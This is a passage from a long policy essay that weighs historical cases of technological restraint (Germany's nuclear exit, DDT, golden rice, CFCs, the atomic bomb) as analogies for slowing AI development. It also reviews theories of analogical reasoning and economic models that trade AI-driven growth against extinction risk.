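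The strongest defence of Germany's nuclear phase-out is that it may have sped up the growth of wind and solar power. Jarvis tested a case in which it added 60 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2020, enough to replace nearly all the lost nuclear power by the end of the period. The extra pollution almost disappeared, but spending on wind and solar farms rose, so the total cost stayed about the same. His estimate includes what Germany paid for those farms but not what other countries gained when German purchases made the equipment cheaper. That gain could be large, but nobody knows how much of it the phase-out caused, since the law that paid for German solar power dates from 2000.

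Jarvis also calculated how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be for the phase-out to break even. He assumes the last reactors would otherwise have closed in 2032, so at €3 billion a year, closing them early costs €63 billion over the 21 years from 2011. The highest estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are about €640 billion. The phase-out therefore breaks even only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over that period was about 63 ÷ 640, or one in ten.

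The worldwide record suggests a much lower risk. By 2011 reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, running 17 reactors for 12 more years carries about a 3% risk of such an accident. A government that dreads catastrophe might still choose to avoid that risk, but the consequences would include deaths from coal smoke.

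Some larger estimates depend on stronger assumptions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, attributes 19,200 premature deaths to the closures between 2011 and 2023, or about 1,600 a year. It assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost output, whereas Jarvis estimates about 42%. The Norwegian engineer Jan Emblemsvåg calculated in 2024 that Germany would have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors and building fewer wind and solar farms. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, showed that he had counted most of the spending on renewables twice, by adding the subsidies to the costs that those subsidies paid for. Jarvis and colleagues do not make this error.

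Some of the deaths also resulted from the order of closures. Germany closed its reactors first and set 2038 as the deadline for closing its coal plants. If it had closed the coal plants first, the same new wind and solar farms would have prevented most of the extra smoke. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* that with the reactors still running, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of German electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9%.

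Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that many Germans remember the fear after Chernobyl, while nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. In April 2026 the former minister Peter Altmaier said on television that the phase-out was a necessary response to public feeling and had done the economy no structural damage (Brussels Signal, *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country*, 2026).

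### The long halt in American reactor building

The United States never banned nuclear power, but it almost stopped building reactors. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, no reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulators who kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, and thinks this probably slowed economic growth.

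Others blame the decline on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decline began earlier, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter in the European series on slow responses to hazards such as asbestos. By September 1974 electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by at least a year. By November 1975 they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. High inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than experts had forecast.

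Changing regulations and high interest rates probably worsened each other's effect on the cost of nuclear plants. When regulators changed the rules during construction, the work took longer, and at the interest rates of around 1980 each extra year was very expensive. High costs have continued since then. The reactor that opened in Georgia in 2023 was seven years late, and the whole project cost more than twice its original budget.

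The halt is therefore better evidence of what a country can lose without nuclear power than of the harm done by regulation. Pushker Kharecha and a colleague at NASA estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. More American reactors would have prevented more deaths, since coal was the main alternative.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

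Several governments have since reconsidered their nuclear policies. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law by 102 votes to 8. Denmark began to study whether to lift its 1985 ban, and the Swiss government proposed allowing new reactors again, eight years after voters had ruled them out. Japan dropped its aim of relying less on nuclear power, and in early 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted one of its reactors for the first time since the accident. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

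Reversing a phase-out policy does not always bring the reactors back. Two more Belgian reactors closed in the autumn after the repeal because their operator had long planned to close them, which left two running. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but the owners were already dismantling the plants. Japan, by contrast, had kept most of its idle reactors in working order. A government that stops using a technology without destroying it can correct a mistake much more cheaply.

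### DDT and malaria

Critics of environmental regulation often say that the American ban on DDT killed millions of people. DDT is an insecticide that farmers sprayed on crops and health workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It also builds up in animals, and it thinned the eggshells of birds of prey such as the bald eagle.

The American ban could not have done so much harm directly. The United States had already eliminated malaria at home. Its ban began at the end of 1972 and did not cover public health uses or exports, as EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) explains. American use was already falling, partly because insects had become resistant and better pesticides were available. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* reports that exports, many of them for malaria control, halved between 1970 and 1972, before the ban took effect. Restricting DDT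 on farms may have kept it useful against malaria, because heavy spraying of crops also breeds resistant mosquitoes. Still, some aid agencies became reluctant to pay for DDT, and nobody has a good estimate of the effect.

South Africa is a better test because it stopped using DDT even for malaria control. Its health workers had sprayed houses with DDT for about fifty years. In 1996 they switched to pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides, partly because of worries about DDT in breast milk and partly because DDT stained walls and people plastered over it. Recorded malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, when more than 400 people died of the disease. In the worst-affected province, KwaZulu-Natal, scientists found that *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that DDT had eliminated there, had come back. It was resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT. The government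 brought DDT back in 2000, and cases fell by more than half within a year.

Other causes contributed to the epidemic. Cases had already jumped in 1996, a very wet year, and severe floods came in 2000. The malaria parasite had become resistant to the standard drug, which by then failed in most patients in KwaZulu-Natal. The province changed to a far more effective drug in early 2001, and a house-spraying programme began across the border in Mozambique at about the same time. Because these changes came so close together, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to DDT. The resistant mosquito is good evidence that the switch did harm, though it would have been fairly safe where mosquitoes were not resistant.

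The epidemic came while governments were negotiating the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Some environmental groups wanted an end date for DDT, and hundreds of doctors and scientists signed a letter opposing one. The 2001 treaty allows countries to make and use DDT against disease-carrying insects if they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. They must notify the treaty's secretariat and report their use, and the members regularly review whether they still need the exemption. Like the Montreal Protocol, which exempted asthma inhalers, the treaty bans uses that are easy to replace while allowing one that saves lives.

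### Golden rice

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and weakens their immune systems, and it is common where poor families eat little besides rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000. They made it by adding genes from a daffodil and a bacterium, so it needed approval as a genetically modified crop. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, and no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially until 2021.

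*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of the harm from the delay, which is about 1.4 million years of healthy life lost in India over the previous decade. The estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that Indians would have grown and eaten it, and it is sensitive to how many would have done so. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that golden rice could save India 1.4 million healthy years annually if the government promoted it well and the rice kept most of its beta-carotene, but only 0.2 million under more pessimistic assumptions.

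Wesseler and Zilberman also use the delay to estimate the costs that India perceived. They assume that a government approves a crop once the benefits outweigh the perceived costs, so the delay implies that India perceived costs of at least $199 million a year. They treat that figure as a measure of the opponents' power. But with this method, they would attribute the delay to opposition even if the rice was late for some other reason.

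Critics argue that the rice was not ready. The first version had so little beta-carotene that a child would have needed to eat an implausible amount, and a version with up to 23 times more appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties Asian farmers grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines reported that its golden rice yielded less than the local varieties. Indian researchers later found that the added genes had interrupted a gene the plant needs for growth, which left it stunted and pale. The institute had to start again with another line. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that these problems, not activists, were the main cause of the delay.

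Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that misguided regulation had still led to the loss of millions of healthy years. The technical and regulatory explanations overlap. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, so developers had to commit early to one line and lost years when it failed. I think technical problems caused much of the delay before 2014, so the estimate of 1.4 million years lost in India is probably too high a measure of the harm opponents caused.

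The later delay is easier to blame on restraint. The Philippines approved golden rice as food in 2019 and for farming in 2021, and farmers had begun to harvest it. In April 2024, after farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued, an appeals court revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific consensus that the rice was safe. By then regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia had found it safe to eat.

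### How often are alarms false?

These cases could be unusual. To find out, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted a case as false only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists all 88, which fall into these groups:

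| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

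Only two of the four genuine false alarms involved restraining a technology. In 1977 the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism does not operate in people. For nearly twenty years, American regulators also approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In the other two cases the government took unnecessary precautions. It vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and it had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

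Hansen and colleagues did not sample all alarms, so their four cases out of 88 do not mean that 5% of alarms are false. Critics of regulation had picked the 88 as their best examples, so one would expect a higher share of false alarms among them than in general. Finding only four is therefore impressive, provided the verdicts are fair.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that they are not. He says that Hansen and colleagues called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and used an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. False alarms can also stay in the large unsettled group for decades, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's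 cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

Reviews of this kind also count prevented harms more readily than lost benefits. Hansen and Tickner correctly classify DDT as a real risk, but that does not settle whether South Africa should have stopped using it. They class nuclear power as a case in which critics overlooked waste and expense, but they do not estimate the deaths from the coal that replaced it. They accept that a full verdict would need the harms and benefits of the alternatives, and they give some figures for irradiation, such as a US Department of Agriculture estimate that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

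Hansen and Tickner add that even mistaken regulation can encourage invention, as worries about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. That is fair, but a complete account would also include the inventions that regulation prevented. Those are much harder to find because a product that nobody developed leaves no record, so critics could not include it among the 88 cases.

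## When a historical analogy supports a conclusion

Supporters of slowing AI can cite the phase-out of CFCs, and opponents can cite Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors. Both sides may have their facts right. Which case is the better guide depends on what AI shares with each technology and whether those shared features explain why restraint turned out well or badly.

### The form of the argument

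An argument by analogy starts from two things that share some known features. If one has a further feature, the argument concludes that the other probably has it too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way about life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Earth has living creatures, so Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the others might too.

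The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the orbits. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the thin air of Mars, though Reid did not know about it. The neutral analogy consists of features of the better-known thing that nobody has yet checked in the other, and the conclusion always concerns one of these.

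The philosopher Mary Hesse, who built on Keynes's work in the 1960s, set out the features of the two things being compared in a table, with a column for each thing. The rows show similarities between the two, and the columns show how the features of each are connected, for example whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. Hesse thought the argument worked only if the shared features caused the inferred one and the second thing lacked nothing essential to that link.

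Counting similarities is simpler but unreliable, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour live in flocks, but that is no reason to think lines of the same length gather in groups. In the second example, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that Mars might have simple life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the case for life is stronger for that warmer Mars. Cold makes life harder, so the extra similarity between Antarctica and Mars today weakens the argument for life there.

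Hesse's demand for a cause is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although nobody knew of a causal link between those properties and the one he predicted. In his 2010 theory, the philosopher Paul Bartha requires a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the predicted one, and some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the second case.

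In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. The proof for rectangles uses the rule that positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The sides a and b have a fixed sum, so the area ab is largest when a = b. A box with sides x, y and z has a surface area of 2(xy + yz + zx), and the square of its volume is (xy)(yz)(zx). The three products xy, yz and zx have a fixed sum, so by the same rule the volume is largest when they are equal, which makes the box a cube. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, but none of them affects the proof.

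Historians have no proofs to carry over from one case to another, so a historical analogy often shows only that a possibility deserves serious consideration. That is all Reid claimed about the planets. The prediction that AI will follow the same path as asbestos is a much stronger claim and needs much better evidence.

### Neustadt and May's two columns

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May tried to stop officials from acting on the first comparison that came to mind. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), officials should first sort what they believe about the present situation into known, unclear and presumed facts. They should then write the analogy at the top of a page and list similarities on one side and differences on the other. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May advised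 anyone who could not find three of each to consult a historian.

Neustadt and May's best example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers considered several comparisons and dropped those with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. They kept the one between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and this comparison helped turn Kennedy against a surprise attack.

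An entry in either of the two columns matters only if it is part of the reason the earlier case turned out as it did. The columns do not show which entries meet this test, but Bartha's conditions help to sort them. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) says that anyone who uses an analogy is making a claim about what caused the earlier outcome, and it recommends asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible. This care is worthwhile because analogies persuade people. In one study the article cites, a historical analogy in a public message raised support for a foreign policy by about 7%.

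### "AI is like fossil fuels"

The statement that AI is like fossil fuels is too vague to test. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, call such comparisons "gestalt analogies", because they convey the size of a change without naming the property that carries the comparison. This one can stand for two arguments with opposite conclusions:

- Banning coal in 1800 would have cost far more than it saved, so halting AI now would too.
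- Governments acted late on fossil fuels and made the problem harder to solve, so acting late on AI would do the same.

Some similarities are irrelevant to both arguments. For example, people have credited both coal and AI with starting an industrial revolution. Both industries include rich companies that lobby governments. Lobbying affects whether a restraint will pass and how many loopholes it will have, but not whether it would be wise.

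Banning coal in 1800 would have been a mistake because people depended on it and because governments could safely have waited another century to address global warming. The argument against halting AI also requires that waiting be safe, but the two sides dispute whether the world can safely wait to see what stronger AI systems do. In Keynes's terms, this question belongs to the neutral analogy, and more knowledge about coal will not settle it. Dependence is also a weaker objection to halting AI, since most proposals would let people keep the AI systems they already use.

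Delay made the climate problem worse because power stations run for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air. AI is only partly similar. Chips become outdated within several years, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. The comparison therefore supports keeping restraint possible more than it supports imposing strict limits immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) also calls for governments to keep the capacity to restrict AI development if they come to consider its risks unacceptable.

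Qadri and colleagues also separate the consequences of a technology's mechanism from those of human choices. Burning coal always produces carbon dioxide, but oil companies chose to mislead people about the danger. AI involves no such chemistry, but companies in any industry could make the same choice if they know more about their product than outsiders do. An analogy limited to that choice supports a smaller conclusion, but much more firmly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state's governor, relies on this kind of analogy. It argues for transparency by citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented data, without suggesting that AI will develop in the same way or that AI companies have the same motives.

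### Removing a technology and not building one

A phase-out takes away something people already use, while slowing AI would mostly delay systems that nobody has built, and this difference affects nearly every comparison between the two. The regime that *The Closing Window* examines would limit the computing power companies may use for training but let people keep running existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

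Human cloning is a closer precedent in this respect, and so is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. No government has tried it on a large scale, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most outdoor research. In 2021 a Harvard team put off a balloon test in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people.

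Stopping a technology is easier before it exists. AI Impacts argues that preventing an innovation takes much less regulation than preventing its spread, because once a design works, other countries can see its benefits and copy it. Stopping it early also avoids most of the lock-in that kept coal plants running, since nobody has to scrap equipment or change habits.

The disadvantage of stopping a technology before it is built is that nobody can measure what the world is giving up. Economists can debate how much British cities owed to coal, but they can only forecast the benefits of an unbuilt technology. For example, medical ethics rules make it hard for researchers to deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

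Restraint can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify ending it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. A halt on AI could have the same problem if it stopped researchers from building the models they would use to test safety methods.

AI does not fit neatly into either group. Companies have built data centres expecting stronger models, and they train new versions to improve products people already use. A halt would take away some of what those companies and their customers were counting on. A ban with a threshold as low as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill could also be partly a removal.

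### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on six features that affected how well restraint worked or what people gave up for it. Each row describes the situation at the date given, and a question mark shows that people seriously dispute the entry.

| Case | Already in use | Harm measured before action | Harm reversible | Substitute at hand | Producers | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
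| Fossil fuels, 1990 | Yes | Smoke yes, warming partly | Smoke yes, warming no | For some electricity | Many | High |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Ozone loss yes, its cause not yet | Yes, over decades | For spray cans | Fewer than 20 for most output | Low |
| Leaded petrol, US, 1973 | Yes | Partly (?) | Not in children already harmed | Yes, at some cost | A few additive makers | Low |
| Asbestos, EU, 1999 | Yes | Yes | No | For most uses | Many | Low |
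| Alcohol, US, 1920 | Yes | Roughly | Partly | No | Anyone with a still | None |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | Yes | From accidents abroad | Partly (?) | Coal at once, wind and solar later | Four companies | Low |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | Yes | No | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | A few governments | Low (?) |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | No | No, only predicted | No | No | A few governments | Very high |
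| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Not in battle | Yes | No | Ordinary weapons | A few armies and companies | Low |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | In laboratories | No | Unknown | Other experiments | A small field | Unclear |
| Human cloning, 1997 | No | In animals | No | For most purposes (?) | None | None |
| Golden rice, 2000s | No | No | Probably (?) | Vitamin capsules, in part | One main project | None |
| Solar geoengineering, today | No | Only in models | Partly (?) | Cutting emissions, slowly | None at scale | Low (?) |
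| AI, late 2026 | Present models yes, stronger ones no | Some harms yes, the worst no | Disputed (?) | Narrow AI tools (?) | A handful of leading companies | High |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The last two entries for AI follow this description.

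No other technology in the table matches AI in every column. AI has few producers, as CFCs did, and great military value, as fossil fuels do. The AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, which is also true of human cloning. Most of the cases that look encouraging because nobody had built the technology also involved little military value, so we can't tell from these cases alone whether restraint held because it came early or because armies had little interest in the technology.

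The atomic bomb is the exception where restraint failed. After the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research secret, with limited success at best. The United States built the bomb within seven years. This is only one case, and it happened during a world war, but it seriously weakens the argument that stronger AI will be as easy to restrain as cloning.

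A more careful way to use the table is to compare AI, one feature at a time, with the cases that share that feature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) does this by comparing AI with nuclear and biological weapons for the possibility of human extinction, and with environmental problems for the economic benefits that a restriction might sacrifice. It also finds that none of the earlier arms and environmental treaties it examines names conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The Statement on Superintelligence does set conditions for lifting its prohibition, so it has little precedent among those treaties in this respect. Moratoria by scientists, such as the one on gene splicing, are a better model for that feature.

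### Which cases people remember

A list of historical cases is not a random sample. In an essay on Verfassungsblog, a website on law, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that abandoned technologies leave little trace, so people underestimate how often restraint has worked. Few people have heard of the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and have given up most of them. When people remember an abandoned technology, they often assume that it could never have worked.

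A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 technologies faced calls for restraint, and people gave up 40 and built 60. If history books cover 50 of the 60 that were built but only 8 of the 40 that were not, a reader will find restraint in 8 of 58 cases, or 14%, although the true share is 40%. Failed bans are also more memorable than successful ones. Alcohol prohibition is remembered through stories and films about gangsters, while the ban on blinding lasers gave people almost nothing to write about.

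Past cases of restraint can also make slowing AI look easier than it would be. Maas accepts that states dropped some past technology projects because they seemed too expensive, unworkable or redundant. Such cases are weak evidence that people can refuse something they want. He also thinks that AI lacks much of what made it easier for a state or company to stop alone, such as a long period of development with nothing to sell.

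Writers also choose and classify cases in ways that suit their argument. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* separates brief moratoria, such as the one on gene splicing, from those that may never end. It counts the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests among the lasting ones because a 1963 treaty confirmed it. But the moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing, so another writer could fairly call it a failed pause.

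Stating the rules for choosing cases helps guard against this. Charlie Harrison, who has studied protests against technologies, looked for cases that resemble AI in what drives development and why people want restraint. By this standard, Barnett's comparison with electricity is poor. Individual inventors did much of the early work on electricity, while a few very rich companies build the leading AI models amid rivalry between the United States and China. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, also differ from campaigners for an AI pause in their motives, because they feared for their livelihoods, while the campaigners mostly fear a future catastrophe.

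This objection affects only part of Barnett's argument. The reasons electricity developed matter to whether a government could have paused it, but Barnett mainly claims that a pause would have been harmful. *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that pausing electricity in 1880 would have held back most other technologies, and that pausing AI would do the same if AI that can replace human labour comes to produce most economic growth. The comparison therefore depends on a forecast about AI, and electricity only illustrates what would follow if that forecast is right.

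Harrison studied nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified crops and geoengineering experiments, and concluded that protesters had influenced several decisions to restrain these technologies. The sample favours that conclusion because Harrison chose cases partly for the chance that protests had mattered. Harrison also spent only a few hours on each case. A reader objected that people had used most of these technologies before refusing them. Harrison agreed that AI is closer to geoengineering in that respect, but thought genetically modified crops might be the best comparison, because companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had turned the public against them. Even with stated rules, the best match depends on which feature one considers most important.

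### Comparisons that do not need close similarity

Academic work on governing AI often compares it to nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use this analogy. Critics object that AI is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that many of the works use nuclear history in ways that do not require the two technologies to be very similar.

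Some works borrow concepts from history. Under the Cold War concept of mutual assured destruction, neither side dares to attack because both would be destroyed. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters each country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. Other works use nuclear history to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled uranium supplies and all dangerous nuclear work. If governments could seriously consider that, a similar proposal for AI chips is not absurd. Neither use shows that a policy would succeed, since deterrence could fail for AI and the Baruch Plan was never adopted.

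The other use Hatz gives for historical analogies is learning what to avoid, and similarity matters more for this use than she suggests. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project despite its tight security. From this, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI company cannot count on a long lead over its rivals in which to finish its safety work. His argument requires that ideas leak from AI companies as easily as they leaked from the bomb project, though it doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb physically.

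The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, by one account in Hatz's review, because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. That is a good reason to expect China to reject an AI agreement that would freeze an American lead, because the explanation depends on rivalry between governments, whatever the technology. The comparison is a much weaker guide to inspections, which depend on whether inspectors can find AI chips as reliably as they can find uranium.

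## The argument from history against slowing AI

Opponents of slowing AI seldom write out their whole argument from history, but most versions of it follow these steps:

1. The technologies that drove economic growth did serious harm and were still worth having.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, and perhaps the most important one yet.
3. Restraining AI would give up those gains, or fail because somebody would build it anyway, or turn into a permanent ban.
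4. So companies should go on developing AI, and governments should reduce its harms as they appear.

Matthew Barnett has defended every step of the argument, but other writers accept only some. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agrees that AI will be very hard to stop but wants governments to control it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose restriction, but because they expect AI to change the world slowly.

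### Electricity, farming and the people who paid

Barnett uses electricity to show how much people could lose from a pause, and farming to show that people later accept even terrible harms. He argues that the spread of farming would have looked like the end of the world to a band of hunter-gatherers 12,000 years ago. For many of them it was, because farmers took their land and whole cultures died out. But humanity carried on, and hardly anyone today wishes farming had never spread. Barnett expects AI systems to become thinking beings with lives and relationships of their own. He thinks human extinction is unlikely and would be very bad, but would not end everything of value.

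One reader replied that the people who took up farming expected to eat the bread themselves. Another pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, and lived as before until farmers outnumbered and displaced them. Barnett answered that most people today are not choosing AI either, since only a few are building it. That is true, but it supports the objection more than his argument, because it means a few people are accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else.

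Industrial technologies have a similar record. Babies who died near coal plants and children who absorbed lead from petrol had no say, and the babies did not live to share the benefits. Large benefits to later generations may outweigh such harms in total, but the harms were still unfair to the people who suffered them.

The claim that growth-driving technologies were worth their harms also rests partly on selection, since a list of technologies that drove growth leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol. A technology can also be worth having and still benefit from regulation. American coal plants saved infants' lives in places with little electricity, and would have saved more with filters.

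Another reply is that no earlier technology that drove growth threatened everyone. However much damage coal and farming did, billions of people survived to benefit from them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Nuclear weapons come closest to such a threat, but they did not drive growth, and governments have tried hard to limit their spread. Barnett's comparison with farming answers this reply only for people who would regard a world of AI systems without humans as a tolerable continuation of ours. Anyone else can agree with him about farming and electricity and still think AI is different, unless the risk of extinction is tiny, and the history of those technologies is no evidence of how large that risk is.

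### Why AI might speed up growth so much

Economists often describe an economy's output with this formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A measures how good the technology is. The exponent α is about one third, so doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a rise of only 26%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but nobody can manufacture workers, so rich countries have relied on slow improvements in A.

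AI that could do any job would remove this limit. Companies could build more workers in the form of chips and robots, and the extra output would pay for the next batch. Some of these workers would do research, which would raise A faster. Barnett's comparison with electricity rests on simple models like this, in which growth becomes at least ten times faster. The models may overstate the effect, because tasks that AI does badly, or shortages of land and energy, could hold back the rest of the economy.

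However, most proposals for slowing AI would let people keep the AI they already have, and businesses would still be learning how to use it. A reader of Barnett's argument estimated that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year as companies adapted it to uses such as robotics. Barnett doubted this, partly because many pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need.

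The economist Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that how much customers would lose depends on the design of the restraint. Gan models a company that divides a growing stock of computing power among its customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In one kind of pause, all the computing power goes to customers, so they keep their services but the company does no safety research.

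Under the opposite policy, the company first devotes everything to safety, then follows its original development path no more than a year late while still using all its spare computing power for safety. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years, but the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the smallest loss to customers under this policy is only 4.1%.

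The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would put it far lower. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan treats this as the central unknown. The model does show that customers would not necessarily lose a large share of AI's benefits from a year's delay, though some policies would take away services they already use.

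### Jones's model: growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has said that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It pays to continue for as long as

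δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so continuing to develop AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop.

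How soon that happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income brings the same benefit, and v rises only with the logarithm of consumption:

v = 6 + ln(c)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to reach 10, ln(c) must be 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So this version of the model recommends accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

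If γ is 2, the formula becomes v = 7c − 1, and v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction. v reaches 10 so early because well-being has a ceiling with this γ. In the model's units, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became.

The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain. The best choice is then to stop at once for every value of γ that Jones tried.

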